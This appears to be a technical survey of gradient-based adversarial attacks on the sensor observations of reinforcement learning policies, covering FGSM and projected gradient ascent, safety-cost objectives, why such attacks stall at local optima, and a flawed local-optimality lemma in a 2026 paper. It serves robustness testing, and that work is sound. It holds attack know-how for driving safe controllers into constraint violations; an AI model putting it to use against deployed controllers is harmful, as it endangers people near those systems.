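# Local optimality of gradient-based adversarial attacks on reinforcement learning policies

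## Attacks on a policy's observations and the safety-violation objective

Reinforcement learning trains a controller, called a policy, by trial and error. The policy receives an observation of its surroundings and returns an action, and training adjusts it to earn a high total reward. An adversarial attack on a trained policy adds a small error to the observation to provoke a harmful action. Many such attacks find the error by following a gradient. They compute which way to nudge each number in the observation to increase some measure of harm, take a short step that way, and repeat. This search may stop at a local optimum, an error that no small adjustment makes more harmful, and miss a much more damaging error of the same size. A tester who relies on the attack would then overestimate the policy's safety.

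*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the danger with a car that reads its position from GPS and plans a route past a wall. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the policy turns the car around the end of the wall with 20 cm to spare, and that every centimetre of forward error in the reading makes the car turn a centimetre too early. A 10 cm error does no harm, but with a 25 cm error the car hits the wall, even though the policy's action would have been right if the reading had been accurate.

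### Safety costs and the attacker's budget

Researchers usually write such a task as a constrained Markov decision process. *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2022) defines it with a set of states, a set of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state after the policy acts. Each step earns a reward r and incurs a safety cost c between 0 and some maximum. A discount factor γ, below 1, gives later steps less weight. The policy should maximize its expected reward while keeping its expected discounted cost at or below a limit κ. For the car, the reward measures progress toward the goal, and c is 1 at each step in which the car touches the wall and 0 otherwise. Benchmark tasks have the same form. *Vulnerability Analysis of Safe Reinforcement Learning via Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*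 (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses one in which a ball-shaped robot runs along a line and incurs a cost whenever it strays too far sideways or exceeds 2.5 metres per second.

The limit κ applies to the average cost, so a policy can satisfy the constraint and still behave unsafely now and then. Liu and colleagues prove that whenever unsafe behaviour would earn extra reward, the best policy that satisfies the constraint (within a slightly enlarged class of policies) has an expected cost of exactly κ. Any attack that raises this policy's expected cost therefore pushes it over the limit.

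At time step t, the world is in state sₜ, and the attacker adds a perturbation δₜ to the sensor reading before it reaches the policy. The policy, whose parameters are fixed, computes the action aₜ = π(sₜ + δₜ). The next state depends on this action and the true state sₜ, so the perturbation can cause harm only by changing the action, such as how a car is steered.

A budget ε caps the size of the perturbation, as measured by a chosen norm. Under the ℓ∞ norm, every reading may shift independently by up to ε. The ℓ2 norm is Euclidean length, so a large shift in one reading leaves less for the rest. With ε = 30 cm and two position coordinates, the ℓ∞ budget allows a square 60 cm wide around the true position, and the ℓ2 budget allows the disc that just fits inside it. The difference between the two sets grows with the number of readings d, because a corner of the ℓ∞ set lies at Euclidean distance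 ε√d from the centre. Zhang and colleagues attack a simulated humanoid with 376 readings under an ℓ∞ budget of 0.075 (on rescaled readings), which puts a corner about 19ε from the centre. A value such as ε = 0.075 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the norm and the scaling.

Attackers also differ in their access to the policy. A white-box attack uses the policy's own gradients. A surrogate attack computes gradients on a substitute model and feeds the resulting perturbation to the real policy. Fan and colleagues use a surrogate attack. They train a substitute policy, a dynamics model and an estimate of the constraint from recorded demonstrations and trial runs, and query the attacked policy only for its actions.

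### Why the attack climbs a stand-in

What the attacker really wants is a high expected safety cost over the episode:

J = E[ Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ], where aₜ = π(sₜ + δₜ) and ‖δₜ‖ ≤ ε at every step.

Liu and colleagues call an attack effective if J exceeds the cost that the same policy incurs without an attack. They also prove that a best attacker exists, that it can use a fixed rule to map each true state to a false observation, and that no randomised attacker does better. The worst-case cost is therefore well defined, but it is hard to find.

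A cost that is either 0 or 1 gives a gradient-based attack no useful gradient. The car's cost is 0 for every forward error below 20 cm and 1, a collision, for every error above it, so the derivative is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it is undefined. An attacker who starts from the true reading therefore gets a zero gradient, which does not show which way to change the reading. If episodes vary randomly, averaging over many of them smooths the step, but each gradient then takes a large batch of episodes, and the attacker has to estimate it from a simulator or real road that supplies no derivatives.

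Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, faced a similar problem one stage earlier, in the policy. Some of their game-playing policies score each available action and take the one with the highest score. A tiny change in the input almost never changes which action that is, so the gradient is zero for almost all inputs. They computed the attack on a softmax of the scores, a smooth set of weights over the actions, and left the policy unchanged.

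The general remedy is to choose a differentiable attack objective F(δ) and increase it by gradient ascent at each time step. Liu and colleagues use a cost critic, a network Q(s, a) that estimates the discounted future safety cost if the policy takes action a in state s and is not attacked afterward. For a deterministic policy, the attack objective is F(δ) = Q(s, π(s + δ)). The critic receives the true state s while the policy receives the false observation s + δ, and the gradient passes back through both networks to that observation. In the car example, a good critic's cost estimate would rise smoothly as the turn begins earlier, well before any contact.

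*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks* (Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues, 2017) describes a gradient attack that uses a reward critic. Zhang and colleagues found that the attack mistakenly gave the perturbed observation to the critic as well as to the policy, so the critic scored each action as though the agent were really in the state the false observation described. The corrected attack, which gives the critic the true observation, was more successful.

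An attacker who knows neither the constraint nor the critic can try to learn a constraint. Fan and colleagues fit a function ψ that charges more for the behaviour of trained imitators than for an expert's, and they set F(δ) = ψ(f̂(s, π_L(s + δ))), where π_L is the substitute policy and f̂ is a network that predicts the next state. (Their pseudocode feeds the perturbed observation to f̂ too, which looks like the same slip again.)

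Jiang, Liu and Kong (2024), in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems*, assume an attacker who does know the constraint, written in signal temporal logic. This is a formal language for claims about quantities over time, such as "the distance to the wall always stays above zero". It assigns each claim a number that is positive when the claim holds and negative when it fails. For an "always" claim, the number is the smallest margin over the whole period. The car's 20 cm of clearance is such a margin, and it shrinks gradually as the reading error grows, over the same range where the 0-or-1 cost does not change. Jiang and colleagues use this number to pick the most harmful next action, then run gradient steps on the observation to bring the policy's action as close to that target as the budget allows.

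### The one-step sign attack and projected gradient ascent

The cheapest search is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). Huang and colleagues carried it over from image classifiers to trained policies in 2017, on four Atari games, in what they describe as the first study of adversarial inputs that interfere with an agent at test time. The method replaces F near the true observation with a linear approximation, F(0) + g·δ, where g = ∇F(0), and maximises that exactly. Under the ℓ∞ budget each coordinate contributes gᵢδᵢ on its own, so each goes to its limit in the direction of its sign:

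δ = ε sign(g).

Under the ℓ2 budget, the best perturbation is the gradient scaled to length ε: δ = ε g/‖g‖₂. If g = (0.6, −0.2) per metre and ε = 0.3 m, the sign attack gives δ = (0.3, −0.3), with a predicted rise in F of 0.24. The ℓ2 attack gives roughly (0.28, −0.09), with a predicted rise of 0.19. To make the norms comparable, Huang and colleagues multiplied the ℓ2 budget by √d.

Both formulas solve the linear problem exactly. How well they solve the original problem depends on how far F departs from linearity within the perturbation budget. Huang and colleagues attribute the method's success to deep networks often being linear over surprisingly large regions. They acknowledge that they chose the method for its speed, at some loss of success rate.

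Projected gradient ascent, usually abbreviated PGD after the descent version of the algorithm, takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treat FGSM as a one-step scheme for the same maximisation.

1. Choose a starting perturbation δ₀: either zero, or a random point within the budget.
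2. Compute the gradient gₖ = ∇F(δₖ) by backpropagation.
3. Take a step of size α. Under ℓ∞, u = δₖ + α sign(gₖ); under ℓ2, u = δₖ + α gₖ/‖gₖ‖₂.
4. Project u back to the nearest allowed perturbation and call it δₖ₊₁. Under ℓ∞ this means clipping each coordinate to the range from −ε to ε. Under ℓ2 it means shrinking u to length ε if it is longer, and otherwise leaving it alone.
5. Go back to line 2 until K steps are complete.
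6. If time allows, restart from a new random δ₀, and at the end keep the perturbation with the highest F.

Published versions of the attack loop differ mostly in their settings. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) gives the loop for a general ℓp budget with a random start, and *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) analyses the ℓ2 form with normalised steps. Fan and colleagues start at the true observation and take sign steps whose size is a fixed fraction of ε.

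These settings can decide the outcome. Ten steps of 1 cm move each coordinate by at most 10 cm, leaving most of a 30 cm budget unused. Sign steps don't get shorter near a peak, so with a large α the search can jump back and forth across it. The starting point matters most when F is flat at δ = 0. One attack from Zhang and colleagues maximises the difference between the policy's action on the false observation and its action on the true one. At δ = 0 that difference is at its minimum of zero and the gradient is zero too, so plain gradient ascent from the true observation would never move. They add random noise to the steps to avoid this.

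Neural networks give F many local maxima, and *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (2022) describes random starts as a way to keep the search from ending at a poor one. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of five images and found that the local maxima were far apart but had very similar values. They note that this does not rule out isolated maxima with much higher values. Their evidence also comes from image classifiers, and the same pattern may not hold for a cost critic applied to the output of a steering policy.

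### Three gaps between an attack and the worst case

The search gap is the difference between the highest value of F within the budget and the value the attack reached. If the worst reading error within 30 cm would give the car F = 0.9 and PGD stops at 0.5, the search gap is 0.4. More steps, more restarts or a better search algorithm can shrink it.

An attack that finds the global optimum of F may still be weak, because F is not the safety cost. The strength lost to this mismatch is the objective gap. Pattanaik and colleagues made an early version of this point about the objective used by Huang and colleagues, which makes the policy less likely to take its best action but not necessarily more likely to take its worst. A badly trained critic weakens an attack more. On a simulated walker, Zhang and colleagues measured an average reward of about 4,620 without attack, 4,589 under a critic-based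 attack, and 914 under an attack whose critic they had trained for the purpose, all with the same policy and budget. Both attacks follow gradients, so most of the difference presumably comes from the objective, though some could come from the search, since a rough critic is also harder to optimize. A surrogate attack widens the objective gap further, because its F describes a policy other than the one under attack.

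The horizon gap comes from attacking each step separately. The cost critic estimates future cost as if the attack stopped after the current step, so its estimate includes a recovery that the attacker will disrupt. An attacker that planned ahead would use several harmless-looking steps to bring the car in too fast and at a bad angle, so that the last reading error only had to complete the violation. Zhang and colleagues give the equation that the best attacker satisfies, in which the value of the next state already includes all later perturbations. Jiang and colleagues concede as a limitation that choosing the best action at each step does not give the best attack on the episode.

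A proof that an attack reaches a local optimum addresses only the search gap, and it shows only that no nearby perturbation does better. It doesn't establish whether F tracks the safety cost or whether attacks chosen step by step form a good plan.

All three gaps bias a safety test toward underestimating the worst case. The attacker's J comes from perturbations within the budget, so apart from sampling noise in the episodes, it can't exceed the worst case over all allowed perturbations. *New CleverHans Feature* (2018) explains that a successful attack on a classifier proves the model can be fooled, but a failed attack leaves open whether another would succeed. Testers run only a few attacks, but robustness, as *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) stresses, is a claim about every attack. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) argues that much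 of the reported progress against white-box attacks was illusory, because models without useful gradients had defeated the attacks without being robust.

Liu and colleagues give an upper bound on an attack's effect, showing that perturbing a single state raises the expected discounted cost by at most 2Lε(pC + γC/(1 − γ)), where L limits how fast the policy's action probabilities change with the observation, C is the largest cost of one step and p is the highest probability, over all actions, of entering an unsafe state next. With L = 1, ε = 0.05, C = 1 and γ = 0.99, the bound is about 10, compared with a discounted cost of 100 for a violation at every step forever. This is a loose bound for one perturbed observation, and it requires a reliable value of L, which is hard to get for a neural network.

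Testing the attack itself is a precaution that takes less work. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes altering the defended model so that an adversarial input is guaranteed to exist within the budget, then running the same attack on the altered model. If the attack finds no adversarial input there, its failure on the original model is poor evidence of robustness.

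## What a local optimum is, and when a gradient attack reaches one

A global optimum is an allowed perturbation δ* with F(δ*) ≥ F(δ) for every δ within the budget. A local optimum only has to satisfy this inequality for allowed perturbations within some distance r > 0 of it, so every global optimum is also a local one. If F is continuous, at least one global optimum exists, because the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ budgets are closed and bounded sets.

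A gradient attack can't check this definition directly, since at each step it computes one gradient and not the values of F all around. It can check whether the gradient still offers a way up. A perturbation δ is a stationary point if

⟨∇F(δ), δ′ − δ⟩ ≤ 0 for every allowed δ′,

where ⟨a, b⟩ is the dot product. The left side is the first-order change in F on the way from δ to δ′. Every local optimum of a differentiable F meets this condition. A minimum inside the budget can meet it too, and so can a saddle, where F rises in some directions and falls in others.

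Strictly inside the budget, the attacker can change δ in any direction, so stationarity means ∇F(δ) = 0. On the edge, the gradient can be large as long as it points out of the allowed set. Under an ℓ2 budget, a nonzero gradient must point straight outward, along δ. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the condition applies to each reading separately. The slope of F must be positive or zero for a reading at +ε, negative or zero for a reading at −ε, and exactly zero for a reading between those limits. A GPS error of 30 cm can therefore be a local optimum for an attacker limited to 30 cm, even if F would keep rising steeply if the error grew.

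### A number that tests for stationarity

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, turned the condition into a number. It is the largest first-order gain still available anywhere in the budget:

c(δ) = max over allowed δ′ of ⟨δ′ − δ, ∇F(δ)⟩.

Under the ℓ∞ budget, the δ′ that solves this linear problem is the corner ε sign(∇F(δ)). Substituting it gives

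c(δ) = ε‖∇F(δ)‖₁ − ⟨δ, ∇F(δ)⟩,

where ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute values. (Under ℓ2, replace ‖·‖₁ by ‖·‖₂.) The attack has already computed the gradient, so logging c at every step costs almost nothing.

The value c is zero exactly at stationary points. If gᵢ is the slope in reading i, then c(δ) = Σᵢ (ε|gᵢ| − δᵢgᵢ), with one term per reading. No term can be negative, because |δᵢ| ≤ ε, so the sum is zero exactly when every term is zero. A term is zero exactly when gᵢ = 0 or reading i is already at the limit towards which gᵢ points. Wang and colleagues list two cases, a zero gradient and a corner, but c is also zero when some readings have zero slope and the rest are at the limits towards which their slopes point.

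A point where c = 0 may not be a maximum. For example, the objective that Zhang and colleagues use, the change in the policy's action, has c = 0 at the true observation, where the objective is at its minimum. But if every reading is at a limit and every slope there is non-zero and points outward, any small allowed move lowers F at first order, so the point is certainly a local optimum.

If F is concave (it curves downward everywhere), its tangent plane never lies below it, so the search gap, which is how far the attack falls short of the best perturbation, is at most c(δ). If F is not concave, it can rise above the tangent plane, and the gap can be larger than c(δ). If F has smoothness constant β, the gap under the ℓ2 budget is at most c(δ) + 2βε², because no two allowed perturbations are more than 2ε apart. Running the attack for longer shrinks c(δ) but does not change the 2βε² term.

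Wang and colleagues tested c on a classifier of small photographs, which they attacked with ten PGD steps of size ε/4. When they grouped the results by c, accuracy fell and loss rose roughly linearly as c approached zero. On 20 images that they followed step by step, c fell consistently towards zero, while the loss levelled off at widely different values. They conclude that c is a more consistent measure of attack strength than the loss. However, c measures convergence. It correlates with attack strength because an unfinished attack is usually weak, but it can't rank two perturbations that have both converged.

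A large c is easier to interpret, since it suggests that the attack has not converged. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024), a study of a training method for robust classifiers, links poor convergence to a rugged loss surface. It argues that, for a single input number, a non-zero c implies that the gradients at successive steps disagree in direction. That inference requires enough steps to cross the budget. With fewer steps, c can stay well above zero even if they all point the same way, so a large c may only mean that the attack was too short.

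### Two peaks and a false report of safety

Take one sensor reading, a budget of 1 in either direction, and the attack objective

F(δ) = 0.3δ + δ² − 0.5δ³, with slope F′(δ) = 0.3 + 2δ − 1.5δ².

At the true reading the slope is 0.3, so the attack moves right. The slope stays positive up to the limit, so the attack stops at δ = 1, where F = 0.8. The one-step sign attack ends at the same point. To the left of the true reading, F dips slightly, reaching the bottom of the dip at δ ≈ −0.136, then rises to 1.2 at δ = −1, so the search gap is 0.4. The stationarity test gives c = 0 at the global optimum, the poorer local optimum and the bottom of the dip.

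Suppose the policy violates its safety constraint whenever F exceeds 1.0. The attack finds a worst case of 0.8, and the tester concludes that no error within the budget is dangerous. Running the attack for more steps would not find a higher value.

Random restarts can reach −1. A start to the left of the dip climbs to −1 and a start to the right climbs to 1, whatever the step size. A uniformly random start lands left of the dip with probability (1 − 0.136)/2, or about 43%. Five independent starts all land to the right with probability 0.568⁵, or about 6%.

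These odds fall quickly as readings are added. If ten readings each contribute a term of this shape to F, then F has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 local optima and a global maximum of 12. A random start reaches the global maximum only if all ten readings begin on the correct side, which has probability 0.432¹⁰, or about 0.02%. A 95% chance of success takes around 13,000 restarts.

A tester could not easily tell from the values found that the search had missed the global maximum. About 80% of the starts end between 9.2 and 10.4, so a tester who ran a few dozen would see scattered local optima with similar values, as Mądry and colleagues did on their image classifiers, and might conclude that the search was close to the best possible. With twenty such readings, even 100,000 starts, the number they used per image, would have only about a 0.5% chance of finding the global maximum. The toy example is unfair to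 gradient attacks in one respect, because its readings don't interact and a search that tried both limits of each reading in turn would solve it at once. Readings do interact in a real network, so that shortcut is not generally available.

### Budgets small enough to leave one peak

If the budget is small compared with the distance over which the gradient turns, F is almost linear within it and there is no room for a second peak. For the ℓ2 budget this has a precise form. Let β bound the rate at which the gradient changes, so that ‖∇F(δ) − ∇F(δ′)‖ ≤ β‖δ − δ′‖ for all allowed δ and δ′. If

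2βε < ‖∇F(0)‖,

the budget contains exactly one stationary point, and it is the global optimum.

The proof is short. Within the budget the gradient differs from ∇F(0) by at most βε, so its length is at least m = ‖∇F(0)‖ − βε, and the assumption makes m larger than βε. The gradient never vanishes, which rules out stationary points inside the ball. On the edge, δ is stationary exactly when the gradient points along it, in other words when the map

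T(δ) = ε∇F(δ)/‖∇F(δ)‖

returns δ itself. Shortening two vectors of length at least m to length m cannot move them further apart. Hence

‖T(δ) − T(δ′)‖ ≤ (ε/m)‖∇F(δ) − ∇F(δ′)‖ ≤ q‖δ − δ′‖, where q = βε/m < 1.

A contraction, a map that shrinks all distances by a fixed factor, has exactly one fixed point. A global optimum exists and is stationary, so it must be that point.

T can also be used as an algorithm. Applying it once to δ = 0 gives the one-step ℓ2 attack, which is within qε of the global optimum. Each further application multiplies the remaining distance by at most q. If the budget is half the maximum the condition allows, q is 1/3.

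Balashov, Polyak and Tremba (2019), in *Gradient Projection and Conditional Gradient Methods for Constrained Nonconvex Minimization*, prove the same threshold and the same q for a function on the unit sphere, where the minimum and the maximum are then the only stationary points. The factor of two also appears in an earlier result. Polyak (2001), in *Convexity of Nonlinear Image of a Small Ball with Applications to Optimization*, showed that a smooth map sends a ball of radius below ν/(2L) to a convex set, where L is the smoothness constant and ν measures how strongly the map responds at the centre. For a single objective, ν is ‖∇F(0)‖ and the thresholds coincide. Convexity of the image alone does not help here, because any continuous F maps a ball to an interval, which is always convex.

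Balashov and colleagues also give a test to run after the attack. If the attack has stopped at a stationary point δ* on the edge of the ℓ2 budget, and ‖∇F(δ*)‖ ≥ βε, then δ* is a global optimum. Any allowed move of length t from δ* must point partly inward, which worsens F by at least ‖∇F(δ*)‖t²/(2ε) to first order. Curvature can improve F by at most βt²/2, so when the gradient norm is at least βε, no allowed move improves F.

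Neither result carries over to the ℓ∞ budget, because a box has flat faces. Consider F(δ) = δ₁ + (k/2)δ₂² with a small positive k. However small the budget, F has local optima at the corners (ε, ε) and (ε, −ε), and it has a stationary point between them at (ε, 0) that is not a local optimum. PGD from the true observation goes straight to (ε, 0), because the slope in δ₂ is zero along the whole path. Under ℓ2, the same F has a single stationary point for every ε below 1/k. *On the Polyak convexity principle and its application to variational analysis* (Uderzo, 2013) extends Polyak's theorem to other norms, but requires that the midpoint of any two points on the ball's surface lie a definite depth below the surface. A box does not meet this condition, because the midpoint of two points on the same face is also on that face.

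For ℓ∞, one sign step reaches the global optimum, the corner δ* = ε sign(∇F(0)), if no component of the gradient changes sign anywhere within the budget and none is zero at the true observation. Along the straight line from any allowed δ to δ*, each reading either stays fixed or moves in the direction given by the sign of its gradient component at the true observation. Because that sign never reverses within the budget, F cannot decrease along the line, so F(δ*) ≥ F(δ).

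This condition is hard to meet for a policy with 376 readings, as in the humanoid task, because a single reading that the policy barely uses can violate it. But even if only one reading has a slope that never changes sign, some global optimum has that reading at its limit, so an exact search can fix that reading there and search over only the others.

The two-peak function shows how conservative these conditions are. With a budget of ε instead of 1, its smoothness constant is 2 + 3ε, and the attack starting from the true reading finds the perturbation +ε.

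| Condition | Holds for ε up to |
|---|---|
| Small budget: 2βε < ‖∇F(0)‖ | 0.068 |
| Slope never changes sign | 0.136 |
| Test after the attack: ‖∇F(δ*)‖ ≥ βε | 0.258 |
| +ε really is the global optimum | 0.775 |

Between 0.136 and 0.775, a second local optimum exists but is the worse of the two, so starting at the true reading happens to be the right choice. Dymarsky (2014), in *Convexity of a Small Ball Under Quadratic Map*, likewise calls Polyak's radius "usually very conservative" and derives a sharper one for quadratic maps. Failing such a condition is therefore weak evidence that an attack is stuck. Passing one would prove that the attack is not stuck, but this requires a reliable β for a network, and the small-budget condition gives no guarantee where the gradient at the true observation is zero.

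### What projected gradient ascent guarantees

When the budget is too large for these conditions, convergence theory gives a weaker guarantee. Balashov and colleagues analyse projected gradient steps with a constant step size, δₖ₊₁ = P(δₖ + α∇F(δₖ)), where P is the projection. If the constraint set is a ball or a box and α is below 1/β, every step raises F by at least (C/2)‖δₖ₊₁ − δₖ‖², with C = 1/α − β. Because F is bounded on that set, the steps must shrink to zero, and so does the distance from δₖ to the set of stationary points.

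They also bound the number of steps. With α = 1/(2β), reaching a point that satisfies the stationarity condition to within a tolerance τ takes at most about 18βΔF/τ² steps, where ΔF is the difference between the highest and lowest values of F in the budget. For the two-peak function and τ = 0.1, the bound is roughly 11,000 steps, while the attack needs 15 when it starts from the true reading. The bound covers the worst case and is a poor guide to a typical run, but slow runs do happen. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* describes image classifiers on which PGD fails to find harmful perturbations within a practical number of steps, although such perturbations still exist.

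The theorem covers plain gradient steps, which shorten as the slope flattens, but not the fixed-length sign steps that most ℓ∞ attacks use. Over d readings, a sign step that stays within the budget raises F by at least α‖g‖₁ − βα²d/2, which is positive only if α < 2‖g‖₁/(βd). Near a peak inside the budget, ‖g‖₁ goes to zero, so any fixed α eventually exceeds this threshold. For example, if F(δ) = −(δ − 0.05)² and the attack takes steps of 0.1 from δ = 0, it alternates between 0.1 and 0 and never gets closer than 0.05 to the peak. This doesn't happen at a corner of the budget, because clipping removes the part of the step that goes past the limit. So in a typical ℓ∞ attack, some readings may settle at their limits while others keep oscillating, and c stays above zero. Shrinking α over time stops the oscillation and lets c approach zero.

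The step-size experiments of Wang and colleagues loosely fit this picture. They trained classifiers on 20-step PGD attacks, with step sizes from ε down to ε/8. Step sizes of ε/2 and ε/4 produced the most robust models, and also values of c more concentrated near zero. Overshooting could explain the poor results at ε, and slow progress could explain those at ε/8, though the experiment does not separate the two effects. Robustness hardly changed when they fixed the step size at ε/6 and raised the number of steps from 10 to 40; twelve steps of that size in one direction already cross the whole budget.

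### Saddles, and the use of noise

An attack that converges to a stationary point may have reached a saddle rather than a local maximum. *About some works of Boris Polyak on convergence of gradient methods* (2023) gives an example for minimization. With the sign flipped, since an attacker maximizes, the function is F(δ) = −δ₁²/2 + δ₂²/2 − δ₂⁴/4. It has two peaks, at (0, 1) and (0, −1), and a saddle at (0, 0). At (1, 0) the slope in δ₂ is zero, and it remains zero after every step, so gradient ascent from there converges to the saddle. From any start slightly off the line δ₂ = 0, it would move away from the saddle.

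The edge of the budget can create stationary points that catch far more starts. An example from Balashov and colleagues, again inverted and centred on the true observation, uses an ℓ2 budget of ε = 2 and

F(δ) = δ₂ + δ₁²/2 if δ₁ ≤ 0, and F(δ) = δ₂ if δ₁ > 0.

Without a budget, F has no stationary point, because its slope in δ₂ is always 1. With the budget, the top of the disc, (0, 2), is a stationary point because the gradient there points straight outward. F is 2 at the top, but it rises along the edge to the left and reaches 2.5 at (−√3, 1). The attack ends at the top from every start with δ₁ ≥ 0, which is half of the disc and includes the true observation. The after-the-attack test correctly does not certify this point, because the gradient there has length 1, which is less than βε = 2.

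The usual remedy is to add noise. At the top of the disc, a random nudge to the left puts the attack on a slope that leads to the better perturbation. *Spatiotemporally Constrained Action Space Attacks On Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lee, Ghadai and colleagues, 2019) states a convergence theorem of this type for attacks on reinforcement learning, taken from a 2015 result by Ge and colleagues. The attacker in that paper perturbs the policy's action, not its observation, and lowers the reward instead of raising a cost. Each step follows the gradient, adds noise and projects the result back onto the constraint set.

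Theorem 1 assumes that the noise is bounded and independent from step to step, with mean zero and equal variance in all directions. It also assumes that the objective is bounded, and that the objective and the constraint function are smooth, with limits on their slopes and on how fast their second derivatives change. Under these assumptions, and with a suitable step size, the search ends with high probability close to a local minimum of the attacked reward. This result is stronger than that of Balashov and colleagues because it excludes saddle points.

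Lee and colleagues admit that these assumptions are difficult to establish for a particular agent. They suggest that a suitable network architecture might justify smoothness, but the independence of the noise is hard to verify. The independence assumption also has a deeper problem, because what they call noise is the error from using a learned stand-in for the true reward. For a fixed network, this error is a fixed function of the action. It is the same each time the search visits a given point, so it does not average out and can shift where the search settles. An attacker can satisfy the assumption by deliberately adding random noise, but then the theorem concerns a local optimum of F, and the objective gap remains.

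The theorem's form does not quite match an attack budget either. Its constraint is an equation, c(x) = 0 (a different c from the stationarity test), which describes the surface of the ℓ2 ball but not its interior. It does not fit a box either, because a box's surface has edges and corners where no smooth equation of this kind applies. The printed statement also seems to contain slips. The update rule does not multiply the noise by the step size η, so the noise would be as strong near a minimum as anywhere else. If η does scale the noise, the stated number of steps, a power of log(1/η²), is too small for the search to cross the budget when η is small. The statement also has no condition excluding very flat saddles, which the search escapes slowly even with noise. It is safest to draw only the qualitative conclusion that noise helps a gradient attack leave saddles on a smooth objective.

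### Kinks in ReLU networks

Many policies and critics use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. If both networks consist of ReLU and linear layers, F is piecewise linear. Its gradient is constant on each piece and jumps at the kinks between them, so no finite β exists and the convergence results above do not apply as stated. Wang and colleagues face a related problem in training, because ReLU violates the exact assumptions of Danskin's theorem. This theorem lets a trainer differentiate a worst-case loss by taking its gradient at the worst perturbation. Their convergence analysis relies on c to ensure that a perturbation is an approximate maximiser. That works if F is concave over the budget, but in the two-peak example c is zero at a perturbation where F = 0.8, even though another perturbation within the budget reaches 1.2.

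Kinks also make c less reliable, because it can be large near a peak and zero far from one. The slope of F(δ) = −|δ − 0.05| is +1 just before the peak and −1 just after it, so under a budget of 1, c is 0.96 at δ = 0.04, although the peak is only 0.01 away. The function F(δ) = max(0, δ − 0.2) is flat around the true reading, δ = 0, because the ReLU is off there. At that point c is 0, and δ = 0 even counts as a local optimum because no neighbour beats it, although an error of 0.3 would raise F.

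Sign steps can fail on a kinked objective that has only one peak. Consider

F(δ) = δ₁ + δ₂ − 3|δ₁ − δ₂|

with an ℓ∞ budget of 1. F is concave, and a sharp ridge along δ₁ = δ₂ leads up to its only local optimum, F = 2 at the corner (1, 1). On one side of the ridge the gradient is (−2, 4), and on the other it is (4, −2). The sign attack therefore steps by (−α, α), crosses the ridge, and steps back by (α, −α). The sum δ₁ + δ₂ never changes, and the attack makes no progress towards the corner. Starting at (0.05, 0) with α = 0.1, it alternates between F = −0.1 and F = −0.4 for ever. Plain gradient steps cross the ridge too, but each pair of steps adds up to a gain of 2α in both readings, so they do climb. A weak attack value here would look like a bad local optimum, and the cause would be the update rule.

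### How hard it is to certify a local optimum

If F is smooth, a tester can usually use its gradient and matrix of second derivatives to determine whether a point inside the budget is a local optimum. It is one if the gradient is zero and all eigenvalues of the matrix are negative, and it isn't if any eigenvalue is positive. At a corner where F clearly slopes upward toward the outside of the budget, the gradient alone is enough to show that the point is a local optimum.

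The hard cases are points on the edge of the budget where some slopes are exactly zero and the perturbation can move only in certain directions. Murty and Kabadi proved in 1987 that checking local optimality is NP-hard even for a quadratic objective under linear constraints, and the ℓ∞ budget near a corner is defined by such constraints. No known algorithm solves every such problem in time polynomial in the number of readings.

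A construction based on graphs shows where the difficulty comes from. Draw one node per reading and join some of the pairs. Let uᵢ = ε − δᵢ be the distance of reading i from its upper limit, choose a whole number k, and set

F = (Σᵢ uᵢ)² − k(Σᵢ uᵢ² + 2 Σ uᵢuⱼ), where the last sum runs over the pairs that are not joined.

At the corner where every uᵢ is 0, all slopes are zero and so is c. If m readings have nodes that are all joined to each other, moving each reading inward by t changes F by t²m(m − k), so F rises if m is larger than k. If the graph has no such group of more than k nodes, then by a 1965 theorem of Motzkin and Straus no inward move raises F, and the corner is a local optimum. Certifying that the corner is a local optimum therefore means proving that a graph contains no fully connected group above a given size, which is a standard NP-hard problem.

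These are worst cases, and an attack on a trained policy may not run into them. But ReLU networks have a version of the same difficulty at their kinks. Where m units switch at the same perturbation, up to 2ᵐ linear pieces can meet, and a single gradient describes only one of them.

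## A published claim of local optimality and what its proof shows

*Vulnerability Analysis of Safe Reinforcement Learning via Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Fan and colleagues, February 2026 version) studies attacks that use gradient ascent on a learned constraint. Its Lemma 1, "Local Optimality of Gradient-Based Attacks", claims that such an attack on a safe policy reaches a local optimum. The lemma is false as stated, but a small repair to its proof gives a correct bound on the search gap. The later version of the paper, *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), omits the lemma.

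### The lemma and its proof

The lemma claims that the perturbation

δ* = ε∇ψ/‖∇ψ‖

is locally optimal for the learned constraint ψ. This is the one-step ℓ2 attack. The objective in the lemma is F(δ) = ψ(s + δ, π(s + δ)), so with g = ∇F(0) the claim is that no allowed perturbation close to εg/‖g‖ gives a higher F.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose another allowed perturbation δ′ gives a higher value of F than δ* does. To first order, F(δ) is F(0) + g·δ, so δ′ must have a larger dot product with g than δ* has. But no vector of length ε or less has a dot product with g above ε‖g‖, and δ* reaches that value, so δ′ can't exist.

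The mistake is in the second step, which draws an exact conclusion from a first-order approximation. The exact expression is F(δ) = F(0) + g·δ + R(δ), where R is the remainder that the approximation omits. A perturbation δ′ can have a smaller dot product with g than δ* does and still give a larger F, if its remainder is sufficiently larger. The argument does establish that δ* maximises the tangent plane to F at the true observation. It doesn't require δ′ to lie near δ*, so if it were valid, it would prove that δ* is the global optimum.

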